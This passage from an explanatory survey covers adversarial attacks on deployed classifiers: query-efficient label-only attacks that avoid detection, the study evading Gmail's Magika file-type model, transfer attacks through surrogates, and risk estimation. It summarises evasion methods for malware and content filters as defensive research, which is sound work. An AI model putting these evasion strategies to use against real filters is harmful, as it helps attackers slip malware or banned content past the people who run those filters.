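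Existing label-only attacks do badly by this measure because the filter flags at least half of their queries. Most use binary search to find the boundary between the original picture and a harmless one. With a precision of 0.001, the search takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about five. An attacker could instead start from the harmless picture and move towards the original in small steps. That takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. Searching first in coarse steps and then in fine ones takes at most about 63 queries, of which two are flagged.

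The table shows how this affects attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. It gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10. A query counts as flagged if the network still returns the original label. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in many directions to choose which way to move, while Sign-OPT only checks whether each direction is better or worse. The total for the redesigned OPT is calculated from the paper's reported increase.

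| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned | About 1.7 million | 686 |

The four original attacks rank in the same order on both query counts, so counting only flagged queries would not have changed the choice between them. The order changes only after the redesign, when OPT goes from the worst of the four to better than HopSkipJump on flagged queries. OPT then makes 267 fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump but almost 1.7 million more ordinary ones, so it is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is near the upper end of the range estimated for social networks. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) have since designed attacks that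 minimise the total cost for a given ratio, instead of avoiding flagged queries almost regardless of how many ordinary queries that takes.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the redesign adds far fewer queries. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. RayS is a label-only attack that flips the signs of the perturbation in rectangular regions. To reach a median change of 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, and the detector flagged 79. If an operator restricted accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

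The perturbations were noticeable at four times the usual 8/255, though the pictures' content was still clear. On the laboratory classifiers, the redesigned RayS had reached 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the 8-bit limit made the commercial detector harder to fool. Adversarial training could have had a similar effect, and an attacker outside the company can't easily tell which was responsible.

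Even 79 flagged queries may alert a defender. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred are more than enough to do so. Transfer attacks avoid this problem if the attacker can train the surrogate without the target's labels.

### An attack on Gmail's malware filter

The most informative recent field study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), concerns files instead of images. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help identify an attachment's type so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues fooled Magika with Google's permission. Google had published Magika's weights and was using the same ones in Gmail, so attackers of this hosted service had white-box access.

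In tests on seven common file types, changing 13 bytes without breaking the files' format made Magika misidentify 90% of them. The researchers also sent one malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. The PDF had to get past other checks too, and a single delivery doesn't show how often the whole attack would work. Google has since changed the production model.

Nasr and colleagues then tested whether keeping the production weights secret would help. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. If Google had only retrained the network from a new random start, ten-byte changes made using one surrogate would have succeeded 35% of the time. With more surrogates, the attack became almost as effective as a white-box one. Hiding which parts of the file the network reads helped more, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates still succeeded more than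 90% of the time.

They also tried adversarial training, which makes this one of the few studies to test it on a model built for production. They trained private networks on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. This helped against small changes, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training covered. Accuracy on normal files fell from 99% to 97% when training allowed up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when it allowed up to 15.

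The result matters for PGD robustness because the attacker had no reason to stay within the perturbation limit ε, and robustness within that limit then offers much less protection. The limit has some meaning for images, which have to look unchanged to a person, but malware only has to run, and a file with 1,000 changed bytes can do the same damage as one with ten.

The training examples, however, came from the fixed public model, as in PubDef, rather than from the network's own gradients, so this did not test PGD training as Mądry and colleagues defined it. Google eventually deployed a different defence, which scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. Against this defence, an attacker with 512 surrogates succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes, though an attacker with the key and weights could still bypass it.

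None of the other hosted targets is known to have been PGD-trained. Amazon's was an ordinary logistic regression model, and Google had not disclosed how its training service worked. The attacks on them show that deployed classifiers are vulnerable to black-box attacks, but provide little evidence about whether PGD robustness would stop such attacks.

### How real attackers behave

All of these attackers were researchers. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malice.

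Apruzzese and colleagues also got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the extra queries may have saved time. Query counts don't measure human effort, which can be a large part of what an attack requires.

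Facebook's spam filter shows why a query attack could fail even on a weak classifier. Its first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change made a difference.

This evidence can miss successful attacks, which is a serious limitation. The phishing samples were pages the detector classified with low confidence, so they would not include a page it confidently classified as legitimate. A successful attack on a spam filter may also never reach a public database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their title's claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors but cites their work as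 evidence, so it adds no independent support.

If they are right, PGD and query attacks are poor models of what most attackers do now. A new phishing page is not a small change to an old one, so a detector could withstand every perturbation within ε and still miss it. But attackers choose whatever is easiest, and Nasr and colleagues argue that fooling Magika was easier than writing malware that evades a specialised scanner. Optimisation attacks are most likely to matter where the operator has published the model or a close relative of it, and where simpler tricks no longer work.

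### Estimating the risk of transfer

An operator can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a small, deliberately varied set instead. They want to give companies a figure for the risk of transferred attacks because laws such as the EU AI Act increasingly require evidence of robustness.

Cox and Bunzel choose surrogates by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. CKA compares which inputs produce similar internal activations in each network and gives a score from 0 to 1. The operator picks at least one surrogate that scores above a high threshold with the target (they suggest 0.55) and at least one that scores below a low threshold (they suggest 0.35). They recommend using five or more surrogates. The operator crafts attacks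 on each surrogate, runs them against the target, and uses regression to estimate the overall risk.

The paper includes no experiments and doesn't specify the regression. The suggested thresholds may also be hard to use, since most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, leaving few that qualify at either end.

Similarity on ordinary pictures may also be a poor guide to how well a surrogate works for attacking a PGD-trained target. Adversarial images made on a PGD-trained surrogate fooled Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network far more often than images made on an ordinary one, although both surrogates had the target's architecture. The proposal doesn't require a robust surrogate, so an operator could follow it and miss the more damaging attack.

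Even a well-chosen sample of surrogates is weak evidence about the worst case. Suppose an operator tests five surrogates and an attacker picks one at random from the same pool. The attacker's surrogate has a one-in-six chance of doing more damage than any of the operator's five. If the attacker tries five, the chance that at least one does so is one in two. A real attacker may also draw from a different pool, or use a stronger attack on the same surrogates.

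Cox and Bunzel doubt that even adequate coverage is feasible. Their method could still help an operator compare two candidate models under the same attacks or find a weakness before release. The highest success rate in such a test is a lower bound on what a transfer attacker could achieve, and a regression on a handful of surrogates cannot provide an upper bound.
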